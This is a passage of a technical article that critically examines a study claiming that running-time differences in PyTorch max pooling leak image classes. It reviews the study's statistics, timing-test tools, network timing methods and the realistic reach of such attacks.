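Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, avoids this problem. It divides the difference between the means by the standard deviation of the individual timings, so in this example it is 0.1 for any sample size. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For two groups of n timings each, t = d√(n/2), so a pair passes the 4.5 threshold when d is greater than 4.5√(2/n).

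With 50,000 timings per class, d only has to exceed 0.028. At that value, if an observer timed one image from each class, the image from the slower class would take longer about 51 percent of the time, assuming bell-shaped distributions. An observer who can average thousands of timings may still benefit from such a small difference, but a count of distinguishable pairs gives it the same weight as a difference of two standard deviations. Shukla and colleagues report no effect sizes.

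### Repeated images are not new evidence

The formula for t also assumes that the timings are independent. Five hundred timings of the same photograph violate this assumption, because anything peculiar to that photograph affects all of them. Max pooling makes this a serious problem, since the number of times it updates the running maximum differs between images of the same class.

Suppose that lasting differences between images account for 10 percent of the variance in a class's timings. With 100 images and 500 repetitions of each, the true uncertainty of the class mean is then about seven times what the t-test assumes. Two sets of 100 images drawn from the same class would pass as "distinguishable" 53 percent of the time. If the share were 1 percent, they would still pass 7 percent of the time. Such a result would show that running time depends on the image, which is itself a leak, but not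 that it depends on the class.

The simplest remedy is to take the median of each image's repeated timings and run the test on those medians. d would then have to exceed 0.64 with 100 images per class, 0.26 with all 600 per class from CIFAR-100, and 0.14 with 2,000 per class from CIFAR-10.

Shukla and colleagues came closer to this by plotting running times for 2,000 different images per CIFAR-10 class. The classes' mean times still visibly differed, so the differences don't depend on repeating a few images. But this experiment has another problem.

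### Drift and the order of the classes

If the researchers time all the airplane images, then all the automobile images and so on, any slowdown during the run makes the later classes look slower. Processors lower their clock speed as they warm up, other programs start and stop, and a long-running program may gradually use more memory. The published scripts flush the caches before collecting the timings "for each class label", which suggests that they time one class after another. Flushing the caches does not reset the processor's temperature or clock speed.

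The pairs of classes are not independent evidence, because a single change in the machine's speed can affect many of them at once. If the machine slowed down after the fifth of ten classes was timed, all 25 pairs with one class from each half would differ in running time, which is as many as ResNet50 separated in CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-100, a change after the fiftieth class would separate 2,500 pairs.

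The results suggest that something like this happened. Shukla and colleagues added up the times of the 2,000 images in each class, ranked the ten classes from fastest to slowest, and repeated this ten times. They report that 80 percent of the ranks were consistent. The most frequent order was airplane (0), bird (2), automobile (1), deer (4), cat (3), frog (6), dog (5), ship (8), horse (7) and truck (9). This is almost the order of the class numbers, which CIFAR-10 assigns alphabetically.

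The class numbers follow the alphabetical order of the English class names, and there is no reason why images should take longer the later their name comes in the alphabet. If the ranking had nothing to do with the class numbers, it would come this close to numerical order about once in 5,600 tries. A slowdown that restarts with each run would explain this order. It would also make the ranking consistent from run to run without any leak, so consistency alone can't rule out drift.

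However, drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A steady slowdown would put the classes in exact numerical order, but the same neighbouring classes swapped places in several runs, which suggests that the images also affected the running time. The match between running times and running-maximum updates is stronger evidence, because the number of updates an image causes does not depend on when it is timed. The count of distinguishable pairs also fell when the researchers replaced the pooling loop, and changing one operator would not remove drift. The pooling leak is probably real, but the whole-network counts may reflect both the leak and drift, in unknown proportions.

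### Tests designed for software timings

Cryptographers have dealt with the same difficulties for longer. *Dude, Is My Code Constant Time?* (Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, 2017) introduced dudect, a small tool that checks whether code runs in constant time on a given machine and needs no model of the hardware. It compares two sets of inputs, usually one value repeated many times and a collection of random values. According to a guide by the security company Trail of Bits, dudect chooses at random which set each input comes from. A slow drift in the timings then affects both sets about equally and mostly cancels out.

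Dudect can compare the two sets with Welch's t-test or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, according to a catalogue of such tools by CRoCS, a research group at Masaryk University. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks for any difference between two distributions, even when their means are equal. In an example from dudect's documentation, Reparaz and colleagues test an ordinary password comparison and get a t-statistic of 1,271 after 370,000 measurements.

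*With Great Power Come Great Side Channels* (Dunsche, Maehren and colleagues, 2024) tested how reliable these tests are by running each one 1,000 times on programs with known timing differences or none. The t-test was set to allow 9 percent false alarms, but its rate was about 30 percent with 15,000 to 30,000 timings and fell to 9 percent only with 500,000. Dudect raised no false alarms, because it requires a t-statistic above ten, but it missed small leaks. When one set of inputs took about 1 percent longer, dudect detected the difference in 0.2 percent of trials with 30,000 timings and in 51 percent with 500,000.

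Their own tool, RTLF, compares deciles, the nine values that divide sorted timings into ten equal parts. It first estimates how much each decile varies by chance:

1. Draw two random samples from the timings of one class, with replacement, and record how far apart their deciles are.
2. Repeat this 10,000 times for each class.
3. For each decile, set the limit so that only 1 percent of these chance differences exceed it, and use the larger of the two classes' limits.
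4. Report a leak if the actual difference between the classes exceeds the limit in at least one decile.

RTLF tests nine deciles, each with a 1 percent false alarm rate, which keeps the overall rate to about 9 percent. It doesn't require normally distributed data, and it can find a leak that affects only the slowest runs. In the same trials, its false alarm rate stayed at or very near the 9 percent limit, and it found the 1 percent slowdown in 98 percent of cases with 500,000 timings.

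RTLF still assumes independent timings. *SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025) showed with simulated data that all the older tools tested raise too many false alarms when slow runs tend to follow slow runs. For the t-test, the false alarm rate can be calculated. If each timing has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, 0.25 with the one before that, and so on, two identical classes exceed |t| = 4.5 about 1 percent of the time. If the correlation starts at 0.9 and fades in the same way, they exceed it 30 percent of the time, which would be 14 of the 45 pairs of classes in CIFAR-10.

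The researchers also found a probable false positive in real measurements. RTLF had reported a leak in mbedTLS, a library for encrypted connections, but they could find no cause in the code. The timings were strongly correlated, and the new tool, SILENT, found no leak in the same data. SILENT resamples blocks of consecutive timings instead of single ones, which preserves the correlation between neighbours.

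SILENT also lets the user choose a threshold Δ, the largest difference that would be harmless, and tests whether any of the chosen quantiles differ by more than Δ. This keeps a very large sample from turning a trivial difference into a finding. Dunsche and colleagues tried it on KyberSlash, a known leak of about 20 clock cycles in an encryption program. With Δ at 5 cycles and 1,826 measurements, SILENT reported the leak in 92 percent of trials. With Δ at 40 cycles, it did so in 11 percent, close to the 10 percent false alarm rate they had allowed.

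SILENT can roughly estimate in advance how many measurements a test needs. For a leak of 20 cycles, it estimated that 785 measurements would give a detection rate of 90 percent, but the actual rate was 69 percent. SILENT allows for short-term correlation between measurements but otherwise requires the system to stay the same during the experiment. If the classes are timed one after another on a machine that is slowing down, SILENT would also report a difference caused by the slowdown.

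### Showing that there is no leak

A test that finds no timing difference may have had too few timings to detect one. Kario (2025) proposes that cryptographic code should pass only if the test finds no significant difference and the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is narrower than one clock cycle. If the interval is wider, more data is needed. The software library *tacet* can similarly return "inconclusive" as well as "pass" and "fail".

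Narrowing the interval to one clock cycle is impractical for a neural network. With a standard deviation of 20 microseconds, it would take about 200 billion independent runs per class, or more than four years of computing at 0.74 milliseconds per run. An interval 100 nanoseconds wide would take about 1.2 million runs per class, or 15 minutes. Testers therefore have to decide how small a timing difference could still help an observer.

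That decision depends on more than statistics. In *Errata Slip #2*, Dunsche and colleagues corrected their 2024 paper, which had described a timing leak in NSS, Mozilla's cryptographic library, as exploitable. The library's developers had at first agreed but changed their minds after further discussion.

### What a sound test of class leakage would contain

A sound experiment would use many different images per class and time them in random order across classes. It would keep the program on one core at a fixed clock speed and discard the first runs, when the machine is still warming up. The researchers would choose the statistical test, the number of images and the smallest difference of interest before looking at the results. They would report the timing difference between each pair of classes in microseconds, with a confidence interval and an effect size, alongside the pair count.

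Two controls would show whether the procedure produces false pairs. The first splits the images of a single class into two random halves and compares them. The second shuffles the class labels among the images a thousand times and counts the distinguishable pairs each time. These counts show how many pairs to expect by chance, including the effects of unusual images and of the overlap between pairs. Finding 42 pairs with the real labels and almost none after shuffling would be much more convincing than finding 42 pairs alone.

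Most of this would need little new code. Shukla and colleagues released their programs in September 2023, with one script to collect the timings and another to count the pairs. A replication could first change the order in which the timing script processes the images, then check whether airplanes are still the fastest and trucks the slowest.

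## Who can observe the running time, and from how far away

A 20-microsecond difference in running time between two classes is useful only to an observer who can measure it and does not already know the predicted class. Some observers cannot measure a difference that small, and some already know the class.

| Observer | What they can time | What is secret from them |
|---|---|---|
| Another user with an ordinary account on the same server | When the victim's process starts and ends | The victim's images and labels |
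| Someone on the network path | When other people's encrypted requests and replies pass | The images and labels inside them |
| A client who times only their own queries | The delay before each reply | Data that the server adds to the query |
| The operator of a server that runs the model in an enclave | When the enclave starts and stops working | The images and labels inside the enclave |

A client who times only their own queries already has the image and receives the label, so they learn nothing new from class leakage. Timing can still help them if the server combines the query with data they can't see, such as a stored patient record. FeatureBleed, an attack on processors that skip multiplications by zero, targets such data.

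*Timeless Timing Attacks*, by Van Goethem, Pöpper and colleagues, describes a similar leak in a web service, HackerOne, where security researchers report software flaws. Searches of private reports took longer if they found something. An attacker could lure a manager to a malicious web page that ran searches through the manager's logged-in browser and timed the replies. The attacker needed fewer than 20 pairs of requests to learn whether a keyword appeared in the private reports.

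A server's operator normally doesn't need timing, because they can read the images from its memory. An enclave prevents that, but the operator can still keep other programs off the processor and fix its clock speed, so they get less noisy timings than any other observer. They can also record the enclave's memory accesses, as in Grover and colleagues' attack, so timing would matter mainly if the enclave's code already hid those accesses.

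Class leakage is therefore most useful to the other account holder and the person on the network, who have no easier way to learn a stranger's diagnosis. (The person on the network may have one if the labels differ in length. Encryption usually leaves the size of a reply visible, and "automobile" is longer than "cat".)

### What "remote" means in the PyTorch attack

Shukla and colleagues present their attack as a threat to cloud services and group it with "remote" side-channel attacks, meaning that the attacker never touches the machine, unlike attackers who measure its power consumption or radio emissions. Their attacker logs in to the server over SSH, a standard tool for working on a distant computer, and runs a script there. The clock is on the server, so network delays do not affect the measurements, even if the attacker is on another continent.

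The script repeatedly checks the list of running processes, which Linux shows to ordinary users by default. It starts a timer when the victim's process appears and stops it when the process ends. In the main test, four processes ran on one core. The victim's process classified the same image 1,000 times while the other three classified random images. The script's timings separated 38 of the 45 pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. A timer inside the model's code, with no other processes running, separated 42.

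The noise may have been milder than this description suggests, because the processes probably did not compete for a single core all the time. A classification takes 0.74 milliseconds alone, so if the processes had shared one core equally, it would have taken about 3 milliseconds with four processes and 6 with eight. In a later experiment with different images, the plotted times run from 1.0 to 1.6 milliseconds per image with four processes and from 1.0 to 1.8 with eight.

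The method works only if the victim's process starts and ends with the victim's job. Software for hosting models usually loads a model once and keeps the process running, since loading takes much longer than classifying an image. The process list would then show one permanent process for all users. The attacker also needs an account that can run programs on the server, which customers of a commercial prediction service don't normally get. These conditions are more like those on a shared machine at a university or hospital, where several people log in and start their own jobs.

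In the preprint, Shukla and colleagues state that the attacker and victim "coreside on the same server", but also that the attacker can obtain the running time by probing the channel between the client and the server. They did not test the second claim, and neither version reports a measurement across a network.

The journal version also suggests that an attacker could block the server's replies, so that the victim's computer resends the image and the server classifies it again. This is doubtful because when a reply goes missing, TCP, the protocol that carries most internet connections, makes the server resend the stored reply without running the model again. The model would run again only if the victim's program timed out and resubmitted the image. The attacker would also need control over part of the network, which an ordinary account does not provide.

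### Containers, virtual machines and managed interfaces

The process list is easy to hide. A container, which packages a program with its own view of the system, normally shows only the processes inside it, so a script in one container would not find a victim process in another. Administrators can also configure Linux to hide other users' processes without containers.

Neither measure stops programs from sharing a processor. An attacker in a neighbouring container could repeatedly run a fixed task and note when it slows down, or watch the processor's cache, as in the Cache Telepathy attack. In principle, either method would show when a classification starts and ends. But Shukla and colleagues did not try this, and the measured times would have to be accurate to tens of microseconds, or their errors would have to average out over many runs.

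Virtual machines separate customers more strictly because each one runs its own operating system, but they may still share a processor and its cache. *Mitigating Access-Driven Timing Channels in Clouds using StopWatch* (Li, Gao and Reiter) presents a defence against timing attacks by one customer on another who shares the same cloud host. A provider can avoid this sharing by giving a customer a whole physical machine, at a higher price.

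A managed interface accepts images and returns labels but does not let clients run programs on the server, which rules out the published attack for ordinary clients. They can still measure the time between a request and its reply, but that time includes network delay.

### How many timings an observer needs

Delays on a network vary from one message to the next, and engineers call this variation jitter. Suppose an observer times n requests from each of two classes. The average times differ by Δ, and individual timings in each class have standard deviation σ. The mean of n independent timings has a standard error of σ/√n, so the difference between the two means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). If Δ is to be at least z standard errors, then

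Δ ≥ zσ√(2/n), and therefore n ≥ 2(zσ/Δ)² per class.

With z = 3, an observer who only has to say which of the two groups is slower will be right 99.9 percent of the time. With a σ of 1 millisecond, a gap of 1 millisecond takes 18 timings per class. Smaller gaps quickly become expensive, because halving the gap quadruples the number:

| Total noise (σ) | Gap of 20 µs | Gap of 10 µs |
|---|---|---|
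| 20 µs (an assumed figure for a timer on a quiet server) | 18 | 72 |
| 30 µs (typical jitter within a data centre) | 41 | 162 |
| 1 ms (a short internet route) | 45,000 | 180,000 |

The formula assumes that timings are independent, but network delays often are not, because congestion lasts longer than one request. If each timing has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before, and the correlation halves at each further step, the observer needs three times as many timings. If the correlation starts at 0.9 and is multiplied by 0.9 at each further step, the observer needs 19 times as many, or 855,000 per class for a gap of 20 microseconds.

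Only the observer's distance from the server matters. Someone who records traffic at the entrance to the data centre can measure the time between a request and its reply, however far away the client is. The data-centre row of the table would apply to them, and the internet row to someone on the clinic's own Wi-Fi.

A bigger difficulty for both is that a patient's scan normally goes to the server only once. With a gap of 20 microseconds between the two classes' average times and 1 millisecond of noise, an observer who knew both averages exactly would guess the class of a single scan correctly 50.4 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Clients can repeat their own queries as often as they like, but they already know the predicted classes.

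### What researchers have measured across networks

In the first well-known attack of this kind, Brumley and Boneh extracted the private key of a web server on their local network by timing its replies (*Remote Timing Attacks are Practical*, 2003). The attack took about 1.4 million queries and did not work across the internet.

Crosby, Riedi and Wallach (2007), in *Opportunities and Limits of Remote Timing Attacks*, studied how small a difference in running time an attacker could detect from a distance. They sent requests to a server that waited for a set time, between 100 nanoseconds and 8 milliseconds, before replying. They collected millions of measurements on a local network and from computers around the world. With 1,000 measurements, a simulated attacker could reliably detect a difference of 200 nanoseconds on the local network and 30 microseconds over the internet.

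Their model, like the formula above, treats jitter as independent and identically distributed. The distribution is heavily skewed, with most replies taking close to the shortest possible time and a few arriving very late, so comparing low percentiles of the two sets worked much better than comparing means or medians.

This makes the formula overestimate the number of requests needed over internet routes. Van Goethem and colleagues timed requests from a Belgian university to cloud servers elsewhere in Europe, with a jitter of 1.03 milliseconds. By comparing percentiles, they detected a gap of 20 microseconds with 95 percent accuracy using 2,926 requests in total. The formula gives a total of about 95,000. Lowering z to match their accuracy target would still leave the estimate ten times too high.

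Their request counts also rose faster than the formula predicts as the gap shrank. Detecting a gap of 50 microseconds took 333 requests, while detecting a gap of 10 took 23,220, about 70 times as many rather than the predicted 25. They could not detect anything smaller than 10 microseconds on this route within 100,000 requests. The limit was 20 microseconds for servers in the eastern United States and 50 for servers in South-East Asia. Within a single data centre, detecting a gap of 20 microseconds took only 41 requests.

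These results suggest that longer routes are noisier, but Crosby and colleagues found no significant correlation between jitter and either the delay or the number of network hops. They tested dozens of hosts, while Van Goethem and colleagues used three regions, so distance may poorly predict the jitter on a particular route. Equipment can also matter a good deal, as one network card in the earlier study produced 10 to 30 times more jitter than another.

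A max-pooling leak of 10 or 20 microseconds would therefore be near the smallest difference that ordinary timing can detect over a short internet route. Both studies also used servers that only waited for a fixed time. A classifier's running time varies between images of the same class, so detecting the leak would take more measurements.

### Comparing the order of replies

To avoid network jitter, Van Goethem and colleagues put two requests into one packet, so that both reached the server together, and checked which reply the server sent first instead of measuring time. The server must work on several requests from one connection at once, which HTTP/2, a newer version of the web's main protocol, allows. The server decrypts the requests one after the other, so it starts on the second slightly late. The researchers compensated by adding about 40 meaningless parameters to the first request,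 so that it took slightly longer to read.

They used this method to detect a gap of 10 microseconds with 11 pairs of requests, and a gap of 100 nanoseconds with 39,342 pairs. The results were about as good as those from timing the server from the same machine.

The attacker has to place both requests in the same packet, so the method works on the attacker's own queries or on ones they cause a victim's browser to send, but not on scans that a clinic's software sends by itself. It may also fail if the requests first go through a content delivery network, whose intermediary servers usually forward them to the actual server separately. Two classifications running side by side would also slow each other down.

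### Reading the server's own clock

An observer of other people's traffic can avoid jitter by using TCP timestamps. TCP messages usually contain a timestamp from the sender's clock, and web encryption does not cover it. In *Time and Time Again*, Vanderlinden, Van Goethem and Vanhoef (2026) subtract the timestamp on the server's acknowledgement of a request from the timestamp on its reply. This gives the processing time by the server's clock, which network delays do not affect. About 88 percent of the web servers they tested met the conditions for the basic attack.

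The timestamps normally count whole milliseconds. A job of 0.74 milliseconds that starts at a random moment crosses a tick 74 percent of the time, and a job 20 microseconds longer crosses one 76 percent of the time. Telling these rates apart at z = 3 takes about 8,400 requests per class, even if the running times do not vary otherwise. This number is the same at any distance and far below the 45,000 in the table, but it is far too many for a single patient.

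Vanderlinden and colleagues also enlarge the timing gap by sending many requests at once, which the server processes in sequence, and timing the whole batch. Compared with ordinary network timing, they detected differences 5 to 33 times smaller and needed 5 to 50 times fewer requests. An eavesdropper on the clinic's traffic cannot use this method, because someone else sends the scans. Linux now offers microsecond timestamps, which would help an eavesdropper considerably, but hardly any of the 730,557 sites in one survey used them.

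### Busy servers

All these methods measure response time, which includes any delay from other clients' requests. The predicted class affects only the service time, which is the time the request would take on an idle server. *Queuing for Secrets* (Bozzolan, Olliaro and colleagues, 2026) models this difference by treating a website as a single processor that divides its capacity equally among all pending requests. A request with service time η then takes η/(1 − ρ) on average, where ρ is the load, the share of time that the server is busy.

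Their attacker wants to know whether a visitor to a malicious page is logged in to some other site, and works in these steps:

1. Send both kinds of request, logged in and logged out, from their own computer at various times of day, and use the quietest period to estimate the two service times.
2. Estimate the current load from the most recent replies.
3. Calculate how response times should be distributed for each kind of request at that load.
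4. Time up to 20 requests from the victim's browser, work out the probability of each answer with Bayes' rule, and give an answer only if one reaches 90 percent.

Of 20 popular websites, 13 had login settings that made the attack possible. In 208 attempts on the researchers' own accounts, the method was right 132 times, wrong 32 times and gave no answer 44 times. BakingTimer, an earlier method based on t-tests, was right 95 times, wrong 10 times and gave no answer 103 times.

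The new method gave more correct answers than BakingTimer, but only 80 percent of its answers were right, compared with 90 percent of BakingTimer's. It required 90 percent confidence before answering, so its confidence estimates were too high. The websites also took hundreds of milliseconds to respond, so the experiment does not show that the method could detect differences of microseconds.

The model's main lesson for class leakage is that load can hide a small gap even from an observer right next to the server. If the server shares its processor equally, a load of 0.7 stretches a gap of 20 microseconds to 67, but random delays grow even more. If the server handles one request at a time, the gap stays at 20 microseconds and the waiting time varies. Standard queueing formulas for jobs of 0.74 milliseconds that arrive at random, again with z = 3, give these numbers of timings per class:

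| Load | Processor shared equally | One request at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 8,100 | 8,200 |
| 0.7 | 15,600 | 53,000 |

The first column assumes that the other jobs vary in length, as in Bozzolan and colleagues' model, and the second assumes that all jobs take about the same time. On a quiet server, detecting the same gap takes 18 timings. The true numbers would be even higher, because successive requests to a busy server tend to wait in the same queue.

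An observer who can see all of the server's traffic can subtract much of the time a request spends waiting in the queue. If the server handles requests one at a time in order of arrival, it starts each job when the request arrives or when the previous reply leaves, whichever is later, and the observer sees both events. Only someone close to the server could do this precisely.

Queues can also give a client information about other people's requests. A query that arrives just behind the clinic's waits for the clinic's scan to finish, so the delay in its reply partly reflects that scan's running time. The client would need to know when the scan arrived and that nobody else was in the queue, which is difficult on a busy service.

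### Batches

Many model servers collect requests for a few milliseconds and process them together to use the hardware more efficiently. If 32 images from different clients share a batch on a single core, their running times add up, and all the replies leave at about the same time. If individual running times have a standard deviation of 20 microseconds, the batch's total has a standard deviation of about 113 microseconds. An observer then needs 576 timings per class instead of 18 to detect a gap of 20 microseconds in the running times of one client's images.

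The wait for the batch to fill adds more noise. If requests arrive at random moments in a collection window of 10 milliseconds, the waits alone have a standard deviation of 2.9 milliseconds, which raises the number to 375,000. An observer who could tell when each batch started would avoid this noise.

The effect reverses if one client fills the batch with images of the same class. A gap of 20 microseconds per image adds up to 20 milliseconds over a thousand images, while the individual variations add up to only 0.6 milliseconds. The total gap would stand out against 1 millisecond of jitter in a single measurement over the internet, provided that the server did nothing else and ran at a steady speed. The whole batch takes about 740 milliseconds, so a change of less than 3 percent in clock speed could hide or imitate the gap.

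Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that their attack works only if all the victim's inputs belong to one class. Their example of a Covid-19 facility does not meet this condition, because some patients will test positive and others negative. The total time of a mixed batch depends on how many results are positive, not on which patients they belong to. For 200 scans with the same gap and variation, an observer on the server could estimate the number of positive results with a standard error of about 14. With 1 millisecond of network jitter, the standard error would be about 52.

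## How timings are turned into predicted classes, and how accurately

Shukla and colleagues inferred classes from timings with a profiling attack, in which the attacker first records how long the model takes on labelled images and then matches a victim's times to that record. Their classifier was correct 99.35 percent of the time, but each prediction used 50,000 timings of images from a single class.

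### Building the classifier

The attacker starts with labelled images that resemble the victim's. They need not come from the model's training data. Shukla and colleagues consider such images easy to obtain, because the attacker and the victim use the same service and probably submit similar pictures. The attacker then follows these steps:

1. Have the model classify 100 images of one class, 500 times each.
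2. Take the median of each image's 500 times. The 100 medians form one row, labelled with the class.
3. Repeat the measurement 1,000 times for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, which gives 10,000 rows.
4. Train a small neural network to predict a row's label from its 100 medians.

The small network is a multilayer perceptron, which consists only of fully connected layers. Its only input is a list of times. The researchers tried five sizes, the smallest with three layers of 50 neurons, and three learning rates, which set how far each training step changes the weights. They used 80 percent of the rows for training and the rest for testing. They also collected 2,000 new rows, 200 per class, to check that the classifier had not just memorised the first set.

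Each row takes 100 × 500 = 50,000 timed inferences, so 10,000 rows take 5 × 10⁸. At 0.7 milliseconds per inference, that is 350,000 seconds, or about four days of uninterrupted computing. The fresh rows take another 19 hours. If a commercial provider charged a hundredth of a cent per query, the queries for the 10,000 rows would cost the attacker $50,000.

An attacker could probably manage with far less. If the classes differ mainly in their average times, ten averages are enough to start with. Timing 2,000 images per class once each takes about 15 seconds.

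Shukla and colleagues report the classifier's accuracy only for their custom network on CIFAR-10. That network's timings distinguished more pairs of CIFAR-10 classes than those of any of the five well-known networks, so the attack might do worse on the well-known networks.

### Accuracy with one process and with several

| Test | Rows collected for training and testing | Times per row | Rows in the reported test | Accuracy |
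|---|---|---|---|---|
| One process | 10,000, plus 2,000 fresh | 100 | 2,000 | 99.35% |
| Four processes on one core | 1,000 | 100 | 200 | 91% |
| Eight processes on one core | 1,000 | 80 | 200 | 83% |

Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time. In the one-process test, the classifier mislabelled about 13 of the 2,000 rows, all from the automobile, bird, ship and truck classes. The timer again ran inside the victim's own code, to get "the least noisy timing traces", according to the instructions Shukla and colleagues published with their programs.

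The tests with several processes used the process-list script instead. In each run, the victim submitted one image 1,000 times, and the run's total time became one entry in the row. The other processes' random images take about the same time on average in every run, so the victim's image still affects the total. But a row of 100 entries requires the victim to submit 100 images of one class 1,000 times each.

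The researchers attribute the lower accuracy to noise from the extra processes, and expect more inputs to improve it. Both multi-process tests also gave the classifier a tenth as many rows to learn from, and with eight processes each row was a fifth shorter. Their scores are less exact too, because with 200 rows the 95 percent confidence interval is about 86 to 94 percent for the first test and 77 to 88 percent for the second.

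An attacker would also have to record the reference timings under the same load as the victim's. The times per image with four processes running did not overlap with those on the quiet machine, so a classifier trained on the quiet machine's timings would be given times outside the range it was trained on.

### Recognising classes or recognising images

The classifier may score well on fresh rows because it has learned how long inference on airplane images usually takes. But if the same 100 airplane images fill the same 100 columns in every airplane row, it may instead have learned how long each of those images takes. A fresh row would then contain new timings of the same images, and the classifier could label it correctly but still be useless on a victim's own airplane images.

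Shukla and colleagues do not say, in the paper or in the instructions for their programs, whether they chose new images for each row. They describe enlarging the dataset by "repeating the same experiment", which suggests that they reused the same images. In a later experiment, on a model trained with differential privacy, they used a set with exactly 100 images per class for both training and test rows, so every row of a class must have come from the same images.

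Even if they did choose at random, they would have had to reuse images. A thousand rows of 100 images each, with no repeats, would take 100,000 images per class, but CIFAR-10 has only 6,000. With the fresh rows included, each image would appear in 20 rows on average.

Fixed columns would make the task very easy. Suppose that all ten classes have the same average time, and that images within each class differ with a standard deviation of only 0.5 microseconds. If single timings have a standard deviation of 20 microseconds, the median of 500 timings has a standard deviation of about 1.1 microseconds. A classifier given the 100 usual times for each class would still label about 99 percent of rows correctly, because the small differences add up over 100 columns. An accuracy of 99.35 percent is therefore possible without any class leakage.

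The published timing data could help settle this. Someone could average each column over the rows for one class. The averages would be nearly equal if the images were random, but some columns would be consistently slower if the images were fixed.

A better experiment would train the classifier on some images of each class and test it on others. A useful control would train the classifier to tell apart ten arbitrary groups of 100 images, each a mix of all ten classes. If it also reached 99 percent accuracy on those groups, the original result would be weak evidence that running time reveals the class.

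Drift in the machine's speed could also have helped the classifier. A thousand rows of one class take about ten hours to collect, so if the researchers timed one class after another, they would have timed each class during a different period. But accuracy fell to nearly chance level after they rewrote the pooling loop, so pooling is the more likely source of the signal. This result doesn't show whether the classifier recognized classes or individual images, because the loop's running time depends on the image in either case.

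### Batches of different images

The rankings of classes by total time come from a more realistic case, in which the victim submits 2,000 different images of one class and the model classifies each once. Shukla and colleagues repeated the ranking with the same images and also with four different batches per class. With the different batches, 80 percent of the ranks (32 of 40) were again consistent.

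The four batches contain images 0 to 2,000, 1,000 to 3,000, 2,000 to 4,000 and 3,000 to 5,000, so each shares half its images with the next. The first and third share none, yet airplanes were fastest and trucks slowest in all four batches. This is the study's best evidence that the timing differences extend beyond a particular set of images, although drift could also produce the same order each time.

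The 80 percent appears to count how often each position in the ranking held its most common class, and it is not the accuracy of an attack. Four random rankings would average 38 percent by the same measure. To rank a victim's batch, an observer would need batches from the other nine classes timed under the same conditions. Without them, the observer would have to compare a single total with stored totals, and the study does not report how often that gives the right class.

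The rankings also cast some doubt on the classifier's result. Cats, dogs and frogs changed places in the rankings several times, even when the 2,000 images stayed the same, yet the classifier labelled every fresh row of these classes correctly from only 100 images each. If it relied on average times, averages over 2,000 images should have separated the classes at least as clearly. It may have used other features of the times, such as their spread, or the machine's speed may have changed between batches. But the same contrast would also be expected if the classifier recognised individual images.

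The attack requires all the victim's inputs to belong to one class, so a mixed batch could produce a confident but wrong answer. For example, the average time for fifty airplanes and fifty trucks would fall in the middle of the ranking, and a classifier that relied on averages might label the batch "cat".

### What one image's time reveals

A patient usually has one scan, so accuracy on a single image matters more to the clinic than accuracy on a row of 100. Shukla and colleagues do not report single-image accuracy, but their result for rows gives a rough upper estimate of it, assuming the classifier did learn classes from new images.

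Suppose that the ten classes have evenly spaced average times and that the times within each class follow a bell curve. Let d be the gap between neighbouring averages, divided by the standard deviation within a class. The observer averages the times of n images and picks the class with the nearest average. They make a mistake if the result falls beyond the midpoint between the true class and a neighbour. Eight classes have a neighbour on both sides and two have only one, or 1.8 neighbours on average, so

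accuracy = 1 − 1.8 × (1 − Φ(d√n / 2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With n = 100, an accuracy of 99.35 percent requires a d of about 0.54. The formula then gives the accuracy for smaller groups:

| Images of the same class (n) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 10 | 64% |
| 25 | 84% |
| 100 | 99.35% |

Timing a single image would therefore reveal the right class less than a third of the time, and most correct answers would come from the fastest and slowest classes. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes the image is timed 500 times to remove measurement noise. If the classifier recognised individual images, the gaps between classes could be much smaller and the accuracy for one new image could be close to 10 percent.

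For a medical test with two classes, the same gap would let an observer classify a single scan correctly about 61 percent of the time if both results were equally common. If only 5 percent of patients tested positive, the observer would do better to always guess "negative". A positive result would be more likely than a negative one only if the model took more than five standard deviations longer than its average for positive scans, which would happen about once in ten million positive scans. The time could still somewhat raise or lower the observer's estimate of the chance of a positive result, but it would hardly ever be enough to diagnose the patient.

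Such overlap occurs in other timing attacks too. *Subnormal Number Attacks on Binarized Neural Networks* describes an experiment with two neurons that differ in a single weight. A coin flip decided which neuron to time, so drift could not favour either one, and each measurement covered 1,000 queries. The times still overlapped so much that the area under the ROC curve was only 0.66, which means that a random measurement of the slower neuron had a 66% chance of exceeding a random measurement of the faster one. Guessing would give an area of 0.5.

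A single timing can reveal much more when the network runs a different number of layers for different inputs. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Weaponizing the Exit*, studied multi-exit networks, which can stop at an early layer once they reach a confident answer. In their attack, the provider trains the network so that images with a chosen property, such as a person's ethnicity, tend to stop at a particular exit.

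The time of a single query identified the exit with more than 99 percent accuracy. On average, 79 percent of the images the attack flagged had the property, and the attack flagged 71 percent of the images that had it. The provider had to build this leak into the model, whereas the pooling leak in PyTorch arises in ordinary models.

### True class or predicted class

Shukla and colleagues sorted their images by the CIFAR-10 labels, which record what each photograph shows, rather than by the labels the model assigned. Their classifier therefore learned to predict the true class. The secret in a hosted model's answer is the predicted class, which differs from the true class whenever the model makes a mistake.

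If a model is right 80 percent of the time, it labels about 20 images in a row of 100 cats as something else. Because the row mixes several predicted classes, its accuracy can't show how well an observer could infer the class the model predicted for any one image.

The order of the layers suggests that the time is tied more closely to the image than to the predicted class. In the custom network, both pooling layers come before the last two convolution layers and the fully connected layers. Retraining only these later layers could change the predicted class, but every pooling window would still contain the same numbers, so the number of running-maximum updates would stay the same. Pooling time can therefore follow the predicted class only because the same features of the image influence both.

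Misclassified images would show how closely running time follows the predicted class rather than the true class. For example, one could compare the average time for cats that the model labels "dog" with the averages for correctly labelled cats and correctly labelled dogs. On a scale where 0 is the average for correctly labelled cats and 1 is the average for correctly labelled dogs, a value near 0 would mean that the time follows the true class, and a value near 1 would mean that it follows the prediction. A value in between seems likely, because a cat that the model mistakes for a dog probably produces some dog-like feature maps.

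A model with 80 percent accuracy would misclassify about 2,000 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. If the average running times of the true and predicted classes typically differ by half a standard deviation, 2,000 images would be enough to estimate the position on this scale with a standard error of about 0.04. The experiment would need no new images, but it would have to record the model's prediction with each running time.

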